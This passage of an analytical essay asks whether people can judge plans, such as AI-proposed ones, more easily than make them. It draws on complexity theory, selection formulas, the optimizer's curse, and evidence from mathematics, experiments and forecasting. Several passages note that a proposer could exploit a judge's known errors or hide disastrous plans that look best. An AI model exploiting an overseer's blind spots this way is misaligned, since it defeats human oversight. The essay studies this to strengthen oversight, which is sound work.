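Littman and colleagues proved that when actions have chance outcomes and the domain is described compactly, checking a fixed sequence of actions is PP-complete and finding a good one is NP^PP-complete. Finding is therefore probably harder than checking, which fits Leike's principle. But checking is still at least as hard as any problem in NP, so it probably has no fast general method. If the outcomes are certain, checking a fixed sequence is in P, because the judge only has to follow the actions one by one.

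Finding a plan and checking one become equally hard when the plan contains loops, such as "keep building until there is a castle". The manager's gates plan, which empties the reservoirs whenever forecasters expect a storm, also loops if the city follows it indefinitely. In compactly described domains, finding a looping plan and checking one are both PSPACE-complete. PSPACE, which contains NP and PP, is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It also appears in the theory of debate between AI systems.

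Littman and colleagues' proof shows why finding a plan adds no difficulty beyond checking it. They turn any computation that uses limited memory into a planning domain with a single action, which carries out one step of the computation. The only plan worth considering is to repeat that action, and it reaches the goal exactly when the computation ends in a "yes". The planner has nothing to choose, but checking whether the plan works means predicting the result of a computation that might run for an extremely long time.

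### Plans that are harder to check than to find

In one case that Littman and colleagues studied, checking a plan is probably harder than finding one. A partially ordered plan lists the steps but leaves some of their order open, as a builder's schedule might. Ten steps with no fixed order can be done in 3,628,800 different orders, and the plan's success may depend on which one the workers follow. Deciding whether a plan's average chance of success over all permitted orders is above a set standard is PP-complete even in a flat domain, while finding a plan whose average is above it is only NP-complete.

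The planner's advantage is that it can choose which plans to consider. If a partially ordered plan's average across its possible orders is above the standard, at least one of those orders must be above it too. The planner can therefore consider only plans with a fixed order, which are easy to check in a flat domain. The judge has to evaluate the plan she receives, and if it is partially ordered, she has to work out its average.

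For example, one of Littman and colleagues' plans for building a sand castle has three digs and two builds, with at least two digs before each build. It permits two sequences. Digging three times and then building twice succeeds with probability 0.656. Digging twice, building, digging again and building again succeeds with probability 0.672. The plan's average is 0.661, closer to the lower figure because more of the permitted arrangements of the steps lead to the worse sequence. If the standard is 0.67, the plan fails as written but passes if the planner fixes the better order.

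The table gives their main results. "In P" means that a polynomial-time method exists.

| Plan | Domain description | Checking a given plan | Finding a good plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, no chance | Compact | In P | NP-complete |
| Fixed sequence | Compact | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Looping plan | Compact | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed sequence | Flat | In P | NP-complete |
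| Partially ordered, average order | Flat | PP-complete | NP-complete |
| Partially ordered, worst order | Flat | co-NP-complete | NP-complete |

The classes in the table are nested, with P inside NP, NP inside PP, PP inside NP^PP, and NP^PP inside PSPACE. Theorists generally believe that they all differ, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE. Every claim that one column is harder than the other is therefore generally believed but unproven, like the claim that P and NP differ.

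Christiano's suggestion of sending plans back works perfectly for partially ordered plans. A judge who accepts only fixed orders can evaluate plans easily in a flat domain and loses nothing, because the best order is always at least as good as the average. Refusing plans with loops, however, can rule out a plan that is certain to succeed. Someone who keeps building until there is a castle is certain to get one eventually, but no fixed number of attempts guarantees it.

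Insisting on short plans can also make the planner's job harder. In a flat domain, a looping plan that can have a separate instruction for every state is easy to find, because a standard method computes the best action for each state in polynomial time. If the plan must be much shorter than the list of states, finding a good one becomes NP-complete, since the planner must work out which states can share an instruction without making the plan worse. A person judging a plan for a whole river needs one short enough to read, so some of the effort she saves could become extra work for the planner.

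Checking can be hard even when chance plays no part. Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024), in *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, studied plans that break a large job into smaller ones. Suppose dozens of work crews each have an ordered list of digging and pouring jobs, and the manager receives a single schedule for all of them that reads "dig, pour, pour, dig" and so on. Deciding whether the schedule keeps to every crew's list is NP-complete, even if digging and pouring are the only two kinds of job and neither interferes with the other. With a single crew, she could compare the schedule with its list, and for any fixed number of crews Brand and colleagues give a polynomial-time method. Checking would also be easy if the proposer labeled each job with its crew's name. Like the two primes, the names are information the proposer may already have, and they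 save the judge a search.

### Estimating instead of proving

The PP results are discouraging for judges mainly because the judge must answer correctly even when a plan's probability of success is barely above or below the standard. A judge who needs only an estimate has a much easier task. Littman and colleagues' compact descriptions let a program simulate a plan quickly by tossing a weighted coin for each fact in turn. For a plan with a fixed sequence of steps, the success rate in 1,000 simulated runs will be within about three percentage points of the true probability 95% of the time, however many states the domain has.

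A judge needs more runs to tell two plans apart when their success rates are closer. The best sand-castle plan beats "dig, dig, build" by 14 percentage points, and about 100 runs of each would usually show the difference. It beats "dig, build, build" by only 1.6 points, which would take about 8,000 runs of each to show. This method can fail for looping plans, because a single run may take far too long.

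Simulation is also poor at finding rare disasters. If a plan ruins the city once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 runs have only about a 10% chance of including even one failure. So simulation may be good enough for a manager who wants a better plan than her own, but not for one who has to reject every disastrous plan.

Littman and colleagues knew of no guarantee that simulation makes finding a good plan easier in the worst case, and they cite strong negative results on finding plans close to the best. If estimates are acceptable, judging a plan therefore has an advantage over making one that does not appear in the exact results. This supports the claim that judging takes less effort, provided that somebody has built a sound model to simulate.

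### Judging an unfinished plan

So far the judge has received complete plans. Judging unfinished ones is a much more powerful ability, because anyone who can always tell whether an unfinished plan can still become a good one can also make a plan. They can add one step at a time, keeping only steps that pass this test. Theorists call this method self-reduction, and Littman and colleagues use it to write down a good plan once they know one exists.

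Suppose a planner can ask somebody who can always tell whether a given beginning can still lead to a plan that meets the standard. On the beach, let the standard be a probability of success above 0.57 in three steps. The planner first asks whether a plan that starts with digging can meet it. The best such plan reaches only 0.563, so the first step must be to build. She then asks whether a plan that starts with "build, dig" can meet it. It can't, so the second step is also to build. A third question rules out digging last. She now has the best plan in the table, which is to build three times, and she didn't have to think of it herself.

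The saving is much larger for longer plans. If a plan has 20 steps with five possible actions at each, there are about 95 trillion plans, but a planner needs to ask at most 100 questions to build a good one. Scoring complete plans doesn't give her this shortcut. For example, if she learns that "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 0.4375, she still doesn't know which step to change.

Chess players face the same situation. Each position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move if both sides play perfectly from then on. A player who could always tell which it was could play perfectly by looking only one move ahead. She would judge the position after each legal move and choose a move that leaves her opponent in a lost position, or in a drawn one if no move wins. Her judgments would have to account for the rules that end long games in a draw, or she might keep a winning position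 without ever winning. Judging chess positions perfectly is therefore about as hard as playing perfectly, and it is easy to tell who has won only once the game is over.

Approving a plan one step at a time is more like choosing a chess move than checking a finished Sudoku. To know whether buying out the lowest streets is a good first step, the manager has to know what the city could do afterwards. If she could reliably judge every possible first step, and every step after it, she could make the plan herself.

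The rules of chess give the player a complete list of legal moves, and the sand-castle planner has only two actions to consider, but nobody has a complete list of the things a city could do about a river. A manager might never think of emptying the reservoirs, yet see at once that it is a promising first step when someone suggests it. So self-reduction doesn't rule out that people can recognise good steps they wouldn't have come up with. It does mean that, if they can, their difficulty in planning would have to come from missing ideas rather than from misjudging the ideas they have.

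The chess argument also depends on the judge being right every time. If a player's judgment leads her to a sound move 99% of the time and her mistakes are independent, she has only a 67% chance of getting through 40 moves without one. A judge who approves a long plan step by step runs the same risk, though many mistakes in real plans can be corrected later.

### Applying the results to people

Complexity classes describe how work grows as problems get larger, not how much work a particular problem takes. For a problem of size 9, a method whose steps equal the cube of the size needs 729 steps, while one whose steps double with each unit of size needs only 512. A method whose steps equal the fifth power of the size would count as fast, but if each step took an hour, a problem of size 20 would take 365 years. The manager has one river and five plans, so she can't use a result about ever larger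 rivers to work out whether judging those plans will take a day or a year.

The results also concern the hardest cases in a class, and typical cases may be much easier. Programs routinely solve large satisfiability problems from industry, although satisfiability is NP-complete. Littman and colleagues mention early experiments in which random PP problems behaved much like random NP problems, and they were hopeful that similar shortcuts would work for planning. But typical cases are a poor guide if the proposer gains by sending the judge plans that are hard to check. Wentworth's point about a proposer that looks for ways to fool the judge is a reason to take the worst cases seriously.

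The theory also assumes that somebody has stated the whole problem exactly, including every action, every probability and the goal. If the manager's river model leaves out the tunnel's substation, even a perfect check of a plan against the model will miss a flaw involving the substation. A problem whose goal nobody can state exactly doesn't belong to any of these classes, because there is no definite question for a program to answer.

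Finally, complexity theory measures how long it takes to reach the right answer, but human judges often reach a wrong one quickly. Even a judge who calculates perfectly can misrank plans if she has a fact wrong. Suppose she evaluates all eight sand-castle plans without error, but believes that building without a moat succeeds one time in eight instead of one time in four. She will give "build, build, build" a 0.33 chance of success instead of 0.578, and rank it fourth when it is actually the best plan.

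## How much can a person gain by choosing among proposed plans?

A judge who often misranks plans can still gain by choosing among them, because she only needs to pick a plan better than the one she would have made herself. How much she gains depends on how good the plans are, how much they differ, how many there are and how accurately she scores them. In the simplest model, a short formula combines these four factors.

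### The selection formula

Suppose the values of a proposer's plans are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. The judge scores n plans and picks the one with the highest score. Her scores are also normally distributed, and their correlation with the true values is r, her judging accuracy.

A plan whose score is one standard deviation above the average score is worth, on average, r × s more than the average plan. The highest of n scores lies E(n) standard deviations above the average score, where E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected value of her pick is therefore

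m + r × s × E(n).

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the average distance between the highest and lowest of n draws as 1.128 for two draws, 3.078 for ten and 5.015 for a hundred. Cook notes that this distance is twice the expected maximum, E(n), because the curve is symmetric, so E(n) is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

The table below sets s at 1 and the value of the judge's own plan at 0. The proposer's plans average −0.3, so a typical one is worse than hers.

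| Plans on the menu | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 2 | −0.24 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.26 |
| 10 | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 1.24 |
| 100 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 2.21 |

With ten plans and an accuracy of 0.5, the judge ends up 0.47 better off than with her own plan, even though the proposer is on average a worse planner than she is. With an accuracy of 0.1, she ends up 0.15 worse off. She breaks even at an accuracy of about 0.2. With an accuracy of 0.1, she would need roughly 450 plans to break even.

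Each additional plan helps less than the one before. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives √(2 ln n) as an upper bound on E(n), which grows very slowly. Doubling the judge's accuracy r, however, always doubles what the judge adds. Ten plans judged at an accuracy of 0.5 are worth about as much as a hundred judged at 0.3. Suppose the manager has 100 hours and reaches an accuracy of 0.5 when she spends ten hours on each of ten plans. Spending one hour on each of a hundred plans is better only if her accuracy stays above about 0.3.

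Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much a flock will improve. *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions and Response to Selection for Milk Production Traits*, a study of dairy sheep, multiplies selection intensity by accuracy and by the standard deviation of the animals' genetic merit. Intensity corresponds to E(n), and the two are equal if the breeder keeps only the top-scored animal. The study simulates choosing the top 10 rams from 30 candidates in Greece and from 600 in France. France has twenty times as many candidates, but its intensity is only a little more than double, at about 2.5 compared with 1.1. *Enhancing Genetic Gain through Genomic Selection* defines accuracy as the correlation between true and estimated merit, the same definition as judging accuracy for plans. It also divides the gain by the length of a breeding cycle, because breeders choose again in every generation.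 Their errors average out over those repeated choices, whereas a city that builds one set of flood defences chooses once and may get a result far from the expected value.

If the river city's five plans are treated as a sample of everything the proposer might have suggested, they have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 50. A manager with an accuracy of 0.36 who chose from many such menus would average about 61, compared with 55 from her own plan. The proposer's average plan is 15 worse than hers, but her choosing adds about 21 to that average.

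In this model, the judge's accuracy, r, is also the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that she gets. At 0.5 she gets half of it, however long the menu. That accuracy also lets her pick the better of two plans two times in three, but Gwern explains that a judge with any fixed accuracy below 1 becomes less likely to pick the best plan as the menu grows. A longer menu therefore helps a judge who wants to beat her own plan, but makes it harder for her to recognise the best plan proposed.

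### Why the chosen plan disappoints

The judge will usually expect more from her pick than she gets. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even if her estimates are right on average, because she is more likely to rank a plan first if she has overestimated it. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54.

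*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that when estimates are right on average, the average disappointment, meaning the chosen plan's estimate minus its true value, can't be less than zero. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the truly best plan's, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best plan, which averages zero because the estimates are right on average.

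The judge's expected disappointment shrinks as the options differ more in value, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. When three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, she picks the best one 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper put her expected disappointment in this case at 0.22, but their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* fixed an error in the simulation and raised the figure to 0.54. When the options are worth −2, 0 and 2, she picks the best one 92% of the time, but her expected disappointment is still 0.21.

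The disappointment is much larger for a judge with an accuracy of 0.5. Suppose the plans' true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true value plus noise. At an accuracy of 0.5, the noise has three times the variance of the values, so the scores have a standard deviation of 2. The highest of ten scores averages 2 × 1.54, or about 3.08, but the plan with that score is worth only 0.5 × 1.54, or about 0.77, on average. The judge does better than she would with an average plan, but she gets only a quarter of the value she expected.

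Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the judge knew beforehand about plans of that kind. In this model, her best estimate of a plan's value is

m + r² × (score − m).

This correction moves each score towards the average. With m at 0 and r² at 0.25, a score of 3.08 becomes 0.77, which is the plan's expected value. If she judges every plan equally accurately, the correction doesn't change their order, but it can change whether she should accept any of them. Without it, a judge whose own plan is certain to be worth 1 would abandon it for a plan that scored 3.08, and would lose 0.23 on average.

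Shrinkage can reorder the plans when she judges some more accurately than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post by lukeprog, illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately labelled 50. The other nine held 45 coins each, but the reader had altered each label by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Their labels ran from 36 to 60, and five were above 50. Anyone who chose the box with the highest label would get 45 coins instead of the 50 in the accurately labelled box.

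The same correction makes a judge favour plans she understands. Suppose the manager judges levees with an accuracy of 0.9 and unfamiliar schemes with an accuracy of 0.4, and both kinds average 40 with a standard deviation of 50. Her score of 80 for a levee shrinks to about 72, while her score of 120 for an unfamiliar scheme shrinks to about 53, so she is right to choose the levee. But she is often least accurate at judging plans she could not have thought of herself, so a careful judge will turn down many of the proposals that could have improved most on her own plans.

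The correction also requires her to know m, s and r. Ben-Haim asks where those numbers would come from, and for a new proposer or a new kind of plan there may be no track record. His own method uses no probabilities. For each plan, the judge subtracts the lowest outcome she would accept from her estimate, then divides the difference by the size of error she thinks plausible. She picks the plan with the highest result. Suppose the manager thinks her estimate of 80 for the basin could easily be off by 40, and her estimate of 60 for the gates by 10. If she would settle for 50, the basin scores 0.75 and the gates score 1, so she picks the gates. If she insists on 60, the basin scores 0.5 and the gates score 0, so she picks the basin. The method still depends on her guesses about her own errors, and she didn't know how wrong she was about the tunnel.

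Choosing the best option is also a different aim from estimating what it is worth. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how to choose among treatments tested in randomized experiments, finds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim. A city that has already decided to build something mainly needs to rank the plans correctly, but to set a budget it needs an accurate estimate of the chosen plan's value.

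Errors that all the estimates share cause less of this disappointment. Smith and Winkler describe several ways to develop an oil field, all valued using the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every option looks too good, but their order may not change. Similarly, if the manager's river model exaggerates future storms, her ranking could stay the same, but she could still end up building defences that aren't worth their cost.

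### Gain without control

In the formula, m is the proposer's contribution and r × s × E(n) is the judge's. When r is 0, the judge picks blindly and her judgment contributes nothing. If her own plan is worth 0, she still gains 1 on average when the proposer's plans average 1, but she loses 1 on average when they average −1.

Choosing among proposed plans gives even a perfect judge only a little control over the result. A choice among n plans conveys at most log₂(n) bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Choosing among five plans conveys at most 2.3 bits, among ten 3.3, and among a hundred 6.6. Specifying a plan of 20 steps with five possible actions at each takes 46 bits. If the manager picks such a plan from ten proposals, her choice supplies about 3 of those bits, and the other 43 come from the proposer and any instructions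 she gave it.

The choice conveys less information if the proposer can predict it. If the proposer is 90% sure that she will take the basin and thinks the other four equally likely, her choice conveys only 0.67 bits on average. She can convey more by choosing repeatedly, by sending plans back with comments, or by describing her goal in detail at the start. Bits don't measure how important a choice is, since a "no" to the tunnel conveys very little information but saves the city from a disaster.

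The proposer decides whatever all the proposed plans have in common. If all five flood plans protect the old town first and the harbour last, the manager can't change that by choosing among them, and she may not notice that anyone decided it. She could reject all five, but only if she sees the problem.

### Plans that are hard to evaluate

The selection formula gives the judge one accuracy for every plan. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, instead model a user who finds some proposals harder to evaluate than others. An AI assistant suggests a change to the current draft of a design, and the user accepts or rejects it. The probability that she accepts is

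σ(κ × [gain in value − ρ × g(distance)]).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 50%, 3 giving 95% and −3 giving 5%. Distance measures how far the proposal is from the current draft, and g converts it into a burden on the user. The number ρ measures how burdensome she finds evaluation, and κ measures how decisively she responds. A large change therefore needs a large gain to be accepted. Zhu and colleagues base this on evidence that people favour the status quo more strongly when the proposed change is bigger, and that complex tasks take more mental effort.

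They tested the idea on simulated users in a small network, where a path leads through two shared points and then splits into four branches of four points each. The user wants to reach the end of one branch. The assistant doesn't know which one and has five proposals to get her there. Her goal is six steps from the start and worth 9.5 to her, and the burden of a jump is ρ times the square of its distance. If κ is 1, she would accept a direct jump to the goal 95% of the time when ρ is 0.18, but only 21% of the time when ρ is 0.30.

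At the higher cost, an assistant that always proposed the point it thought most valuable never got the user to her goal in 200 runs. Two assistants that took her limits into account, but planned only one proposal ahead, succeeded in 20.0% and 21.5% of runs. Zhu and colleagues' planner, which looks two proposals ahead and considers what each answer would reveal about the user, succeeded in 51.5%. An assistant that knew the user's goal and limits from the start succeeded in 99%. In this task, the user's limits alone rarely prevented success, and most failures happened because the assistant didn't know what she wanted or could evaluate.

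A second test isolated the value of learning from her answers. With only two proposals to make, the planner started with a modest one to find out which goal she preferred, and it succeeded in 81.5% of runs. An otherwise similar planner that didn't anticipate learning from her answer succeeded in 55.5%. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the proposal that reveals most about a user's evaluation cost is one she will probably reject. In their example, she is equally likely to accept or reject a change at distance 2, but the most informative change is at a distance of about 3, where she accepts fewer than one in five.

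The planner didn't help when evaluating plans took little effort, or when steps that suit every user were already valuable enough. Every user was simulated and followed the formula that the planner assumed, so the results don't show that people respond this way. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the right measure of distance probably depends on the task. A plan that is close to the current draft can also be far from what the person knows, and vice versa. For example, the manager may find a one-line change to the software that runs the pumps harder to judge than a whole new levee.

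In this model, a plan that is hard to evaluate is always less likely to be accepted. The model therefore covers a judge who misses good plans because they are too unfamiliar, but not one who accepts a bad plan because she can't see what is wrong with it, as the manager might have done with the tunnel.

### Similar plans and rare disasters

The selection formula also assumes that the plans are independent, but one AI system may produce ten versions of the same idea. Suppose the ten plans still average −0.3, but their values have a correlation of 0.75. The standard deviation within a menu then halves. If the judge's errors stay the same size, her accuracy within the menu falls from 0.5 to 0.28, because smaller differences are harder to see. Her pick is worth −0.09 instead of 0.47, so she would do better with her own plan.

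The formula also treats her errors as random noise, unrelated to how the proposer made the plans. A proposer that learns which errors she makes can exploit them, and her accuracy could then fall to zero or below. If it were negative, each additional plan would worsen her expected result.

Finally, a bell curve with a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 makes a disaster, such as a plan worth −100, practically impossible. Suppose instead that one plan in a hundred is worth −100 and looks no different from the rest. The judge with ten plans and an accuracy of 0.5 then gets −0.53 on average instead of 0.47. If the disastrous plans look better than all the others, perhaps because they don't account for a downside that the others do, she will pick one whenever one is proposed. That happens 10% of the time with ten plans and 63% of the time with a hundred.

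## In which domains is judging a plan as hard as making one?

The selection formula depends on judging accuracy, which varies greatly between kinds of plan. Judging is easy when the judge can watch a plan work or run a test that settles whether it will. Without such a test, she has to predict what the plan will do, just as the proposer did, so her advantage shrinks or disappears.

### Outcomes that come late or never

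Suppose the river city wants protection from a flood that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening in any year. The chance of at least one such flood in thirty years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. So the defences will probably go thirty years without facing the flood the city built them for. A good plan and a bad one would then look the same, and the manager would not learn whether she had chosen well.

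Scientists have often misjudged ideas they had not yet tested. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science advances despite such errors because researchers keep testing ideas and discarding the failures. This works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. A manager who approves one set of flood defences relies on the same fallible judgment without later rounds of correction.

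Sometimes studying a proposal more closely isn't enough to judge it. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth imagines reading a paper which claims that a protein called FoxO mediates inflammation during a type of skull surgery. He could look for clumsily faked data or signs that the researchers had tried many analyses and kept the best, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the result is right. Someone would have to repeat the experiment, which could take as much work as the original.

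A trial can make judging the easier task again. The city could empty its reservoirs before one ordinary storm, see how well the forecasts and gates worked, and stop if they worked badly. A tunnel is harder to try out this way, because boring a tenth of it would teach the city little about the pumps.

### Goals the judge cannot state

Wentworth's best-known example in that discussion is choosing the refrigerator that is best for him by his own long-term values. To turn this into a problem of the kind complexity theorists study, he would have to write down a test that only the best refrigerator passes, and he has no idea how to do that. He argues that even a perfect simulation of himself wouldn't help, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses is the same as what he values in the long run. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best for him,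 he couldn't check it, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct.

One reader replied that this has little to do with how hard problems are to compute. If Wentworth could write a formula that scored refrigerators, he could trivially choose one by scoring them all and taking the highest. Another reader didn't much care whether his refrigerator had flaws he had missed, unless building a better one from scratch was easier than noticing them.

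The second reply is strong. A goal that nobody can state makes planning harder as well as judging, so it doesn't by itself make judging the harder task. It does rule out verification, since there is no stated standard to check the plan against. Evaluation is still possible, just as a shopper can tell that a refrigerator is too loud without a theory of her values. But someone who plans for herself can consult her unstated preferences at every step, while someone who receives a finished plan has to notice where it went against them. The manager has dollar figures for flood damage and costs, but the wetland plan would also end a neighbourhood, and she may have no settled view of what that is worth.

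This problem gets harder as the judge considers broader goals. A programmer in the same discussion says he can review a colleague's finished code much faster than he could write it, but he often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build unless he knows the plan for the whole project. After a few months he can see whether customers use the feature, but he still doesn't know whether the company is making the right sort of product. To be confident about that, he would rather make the decision himself.

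### Plans that fail if one part fails

In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once, and every part has to work. Wentworth does his best to make the backup yellow connector widget, but the launch fails. He still can't tell whether he did his job correctly, because finding out which parts failed would be a large and expensive project.

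Suppose a product works only if all 100 of its parts are sound, and each part has a 99% chance of being sound, independently of the others. The chance that the product works is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A reviewer who finds and fixes some of the faulty parts improves those odds as follows.

| Share of faulty parts the reviewer catches | Chance that the product works |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
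| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Christiano thinks it is enough for faults to have a meaningful chance of being discovered. A reviewer who catches half of them meets that standard, but here the product still fails about two times in five. To approve the product with confidence, she has to examine all 100 parts. She also can't tell from a failed launch which of her 100 judgments was wrong.

The difficulty is much smaller if workers can test each part separately before the launch, or if the product can survive a few failures. A manager could ask for five small storage basins instead of one large one. If one leaked, the city would lose a fifth of its storage, and engineers would know which basin to repair.

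### Rivals who respond

Suppose the manager values the levee at 30, assuming nothing else along the river changes. The town on the opposite bank may respond by raising its own wall. The river would then run higher between the two walls, and the levee might be worth only 10. To judge the plan, she has to predict the town's response, her own best response to that, and so on, as a chess player does. Three rounds with ten options on each side give a million possible sequences. A small trial may not help, because the town has no reason to respond until the city builds something that affects it.

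Attackers cause the same trouble for anyone who judges software. Wentworth imagines paying a contractor for part of an app and receiving a large amount of code, which he has to check for security holes. Suppose the program fails on just one of 4.3 billion possible inputs. A million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of finding that input, so the program will seem reliable. But an attacker who reads the code can work out which input to send. The contractor had to guard against the same attacks, but she could avoid any technique she didn't fully understand, while a reviewer has to understand whatever techniques she used.

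### Bounded and unbounded checks

Some checks take nearly all the skill of the person who did the work. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics teaching, Osano (2026) distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. A bounded check confirms an answer with little work, without reconstructing how anyone found it. Suppose an AI system tells a student that the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches the vector (1, 1) to three times its length without changing its direction. Even if she doesn't know how to find such vectors, she can multiply the matrix by the vector, get (2 + 1, 1 + 2) = (3, 3), and see that the answer is right.

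No such calculation can settle an unbounded check. Osano's examples include deciding whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible, and whether exponential or logistic growth is the better model. Exponential growth continues without limit, while logistic growth levels off. Suppose somebody puts ten fish in a pond that can support 1,000, and the population initially grows at a rate of 0.5 a year. The exponential model predicts 74 fish after four years and the logistic model predicts 69, so an early count might not distinguish them. After twelve years the predictions are 4,034 and 803. A student could confirm by substitution that each formula solves its own equation, but that bounded check wouldn't show which equation describes the pond.

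Osano argues that anyone making an unbounded check needs roughly as much skill as the person who did the work, and often more, because it is easier to avoid a convincing mistake than to spot one in someone else's work. The paper offers no new data for this, but it cites research in which undergraduates often judged proofs by surface features such as format and the use of symbols. It also cites a review that found only a weak correlation between how well people thought they had understood technical material and how well they actually had. People may therefore not realize when they lack the skill to judge something.

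However, a judge who needs the maker's competence may not need as much time. A mathematician might take two years to find a proof that another mathematician could check in two weeks. Unbounded checks therefore count more against the claim that people can recognise what they could not make than against the claim that judging takes less effort than making.

People can sometimes turn an unbounded check into a bounded one by stating exactly what they want, but that can take a lot of work. For example, programs called formal verifiers can prove that code meets a written specification. Wentworth says that writing the specification for his contractor's code would take at least as much work as writing the code. He also expects that a security expert would distrust the verifier's assumptions.

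### 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most took an average of about three hours of computing on the scale of its ChatGPT Pro service. Many of the results, but not all, have proofs in the formal language Lean, which limits the work needed to check them. OpenAI says that some of the results without a formal proof could contain issues, which it promises to correct.

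If a result has a Lean proof, readers only have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and that statement is usually much shorter than the proof. Without a Lean proof, an expert has to work through the argument. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically take months or years to review a major result. Even at 20 hours per manuscript, one referee would need more than seven years of full-time work to review all 722. Without machine checking, people would take far longer to judge these manuscripts than the model took to produce them.

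Poor writing makes expert review harder still. Later that week, Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reported that several of the papers had already been retracted or amended. It also described a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. He could have learned from a Lean proof that the result was true, but not why it was true or what he could do with it.

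OpenAI had avoided this mixture in a smaller release in August. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model wrote a Lean proof of every result, and finding all ten solutions took roughly $2,000 of computing. Six months earlier, the company had attempted ten research problems set by mathematicians, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August, the model had taken over the work of writing proofs that a program could check, though mathematics was no easier for people to judge.

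### How well do people forecast human-made plans?

Few plans outside mathematics come with anything like a Lean proof, so people usually have to forecast a plan's results. Researchers have compared such forecasts with actual results for several kinds of human-made plans.

Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science*, tested 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise. Thirty scientists, working in small teams, designed the programmes, and 61,293 members of an American gym chain took part. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. Laypeople, professors of public health and practitioners of behavioural science forecast the effects without seeing the results. The correlation between their forecasts and the measured effects was about 0.02. By the selection formula, a judge with that accuracy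 who picked the programme with the highest forecast out of the 54 would gain only about a twentieth of a standard deviation over a random pick.

That correlation probably understates what the forecasters knew. The programmes differed only moderately in their effects and had about 1,100 participants each on average, so chance would have kept even a forecaster who knew each programme's true effect from scoring a 1. But people also failed to predict the result of a much larger experiment. *A 680,000-Person Megastudy of Nudges to Encourage Vaccination in Pharmacies* (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) compared 22 sets of text messages about flu vaccination. The most effective set told patients twice that a vaccine was waiting for them, and neither experts nor laypeople had predicted that it would do best.

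Software companies test thousands of ideas on their own customers by showing a change to one group and not to another. In *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009), Kohavi, Crook and colleagues reported that only about a third of the ideas tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. Another third made no significant difference, and the rest made it worse. Someone had thought each of these ideas was good enough to build. In *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017), Kohavi and Thomke reported that only 10–20% of experiments at Google and at Microsoft's search engine Bing succeeded.

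These shares don't measure how accurately people judge ideas, because nobody knows how often the rejected ideas would have worked. Kohavi and Thomke describe one good idea that managers nearly missed, an employee's suggestion for a small change to how Bing displayed ad headlines. It sat among the low-priority ideas for more than six months. When an engineer finally tested it, revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Misjudging such ideas does Microsoft relatively little harm as long as it tests them, because an experiment is cheap and produces results within days or weeks.

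Judges of business plans have no such test. McKenzie and Sansone (2019), in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success Is Hard*, studied a Nigerian competition that attracted nearly 24,000 applicants and gave the winners grants of about $50,000 each. The judges' scores for the plans did not correlate with the businesses' survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. Some simple facts about the applicants, such as age, gender and line of business, predicted these outcomes slightly, and machine learning did not do noticeably better. The comparison covers only applicants who reached the later rounds, so the judges may still have been able to recognise hopeless plans.

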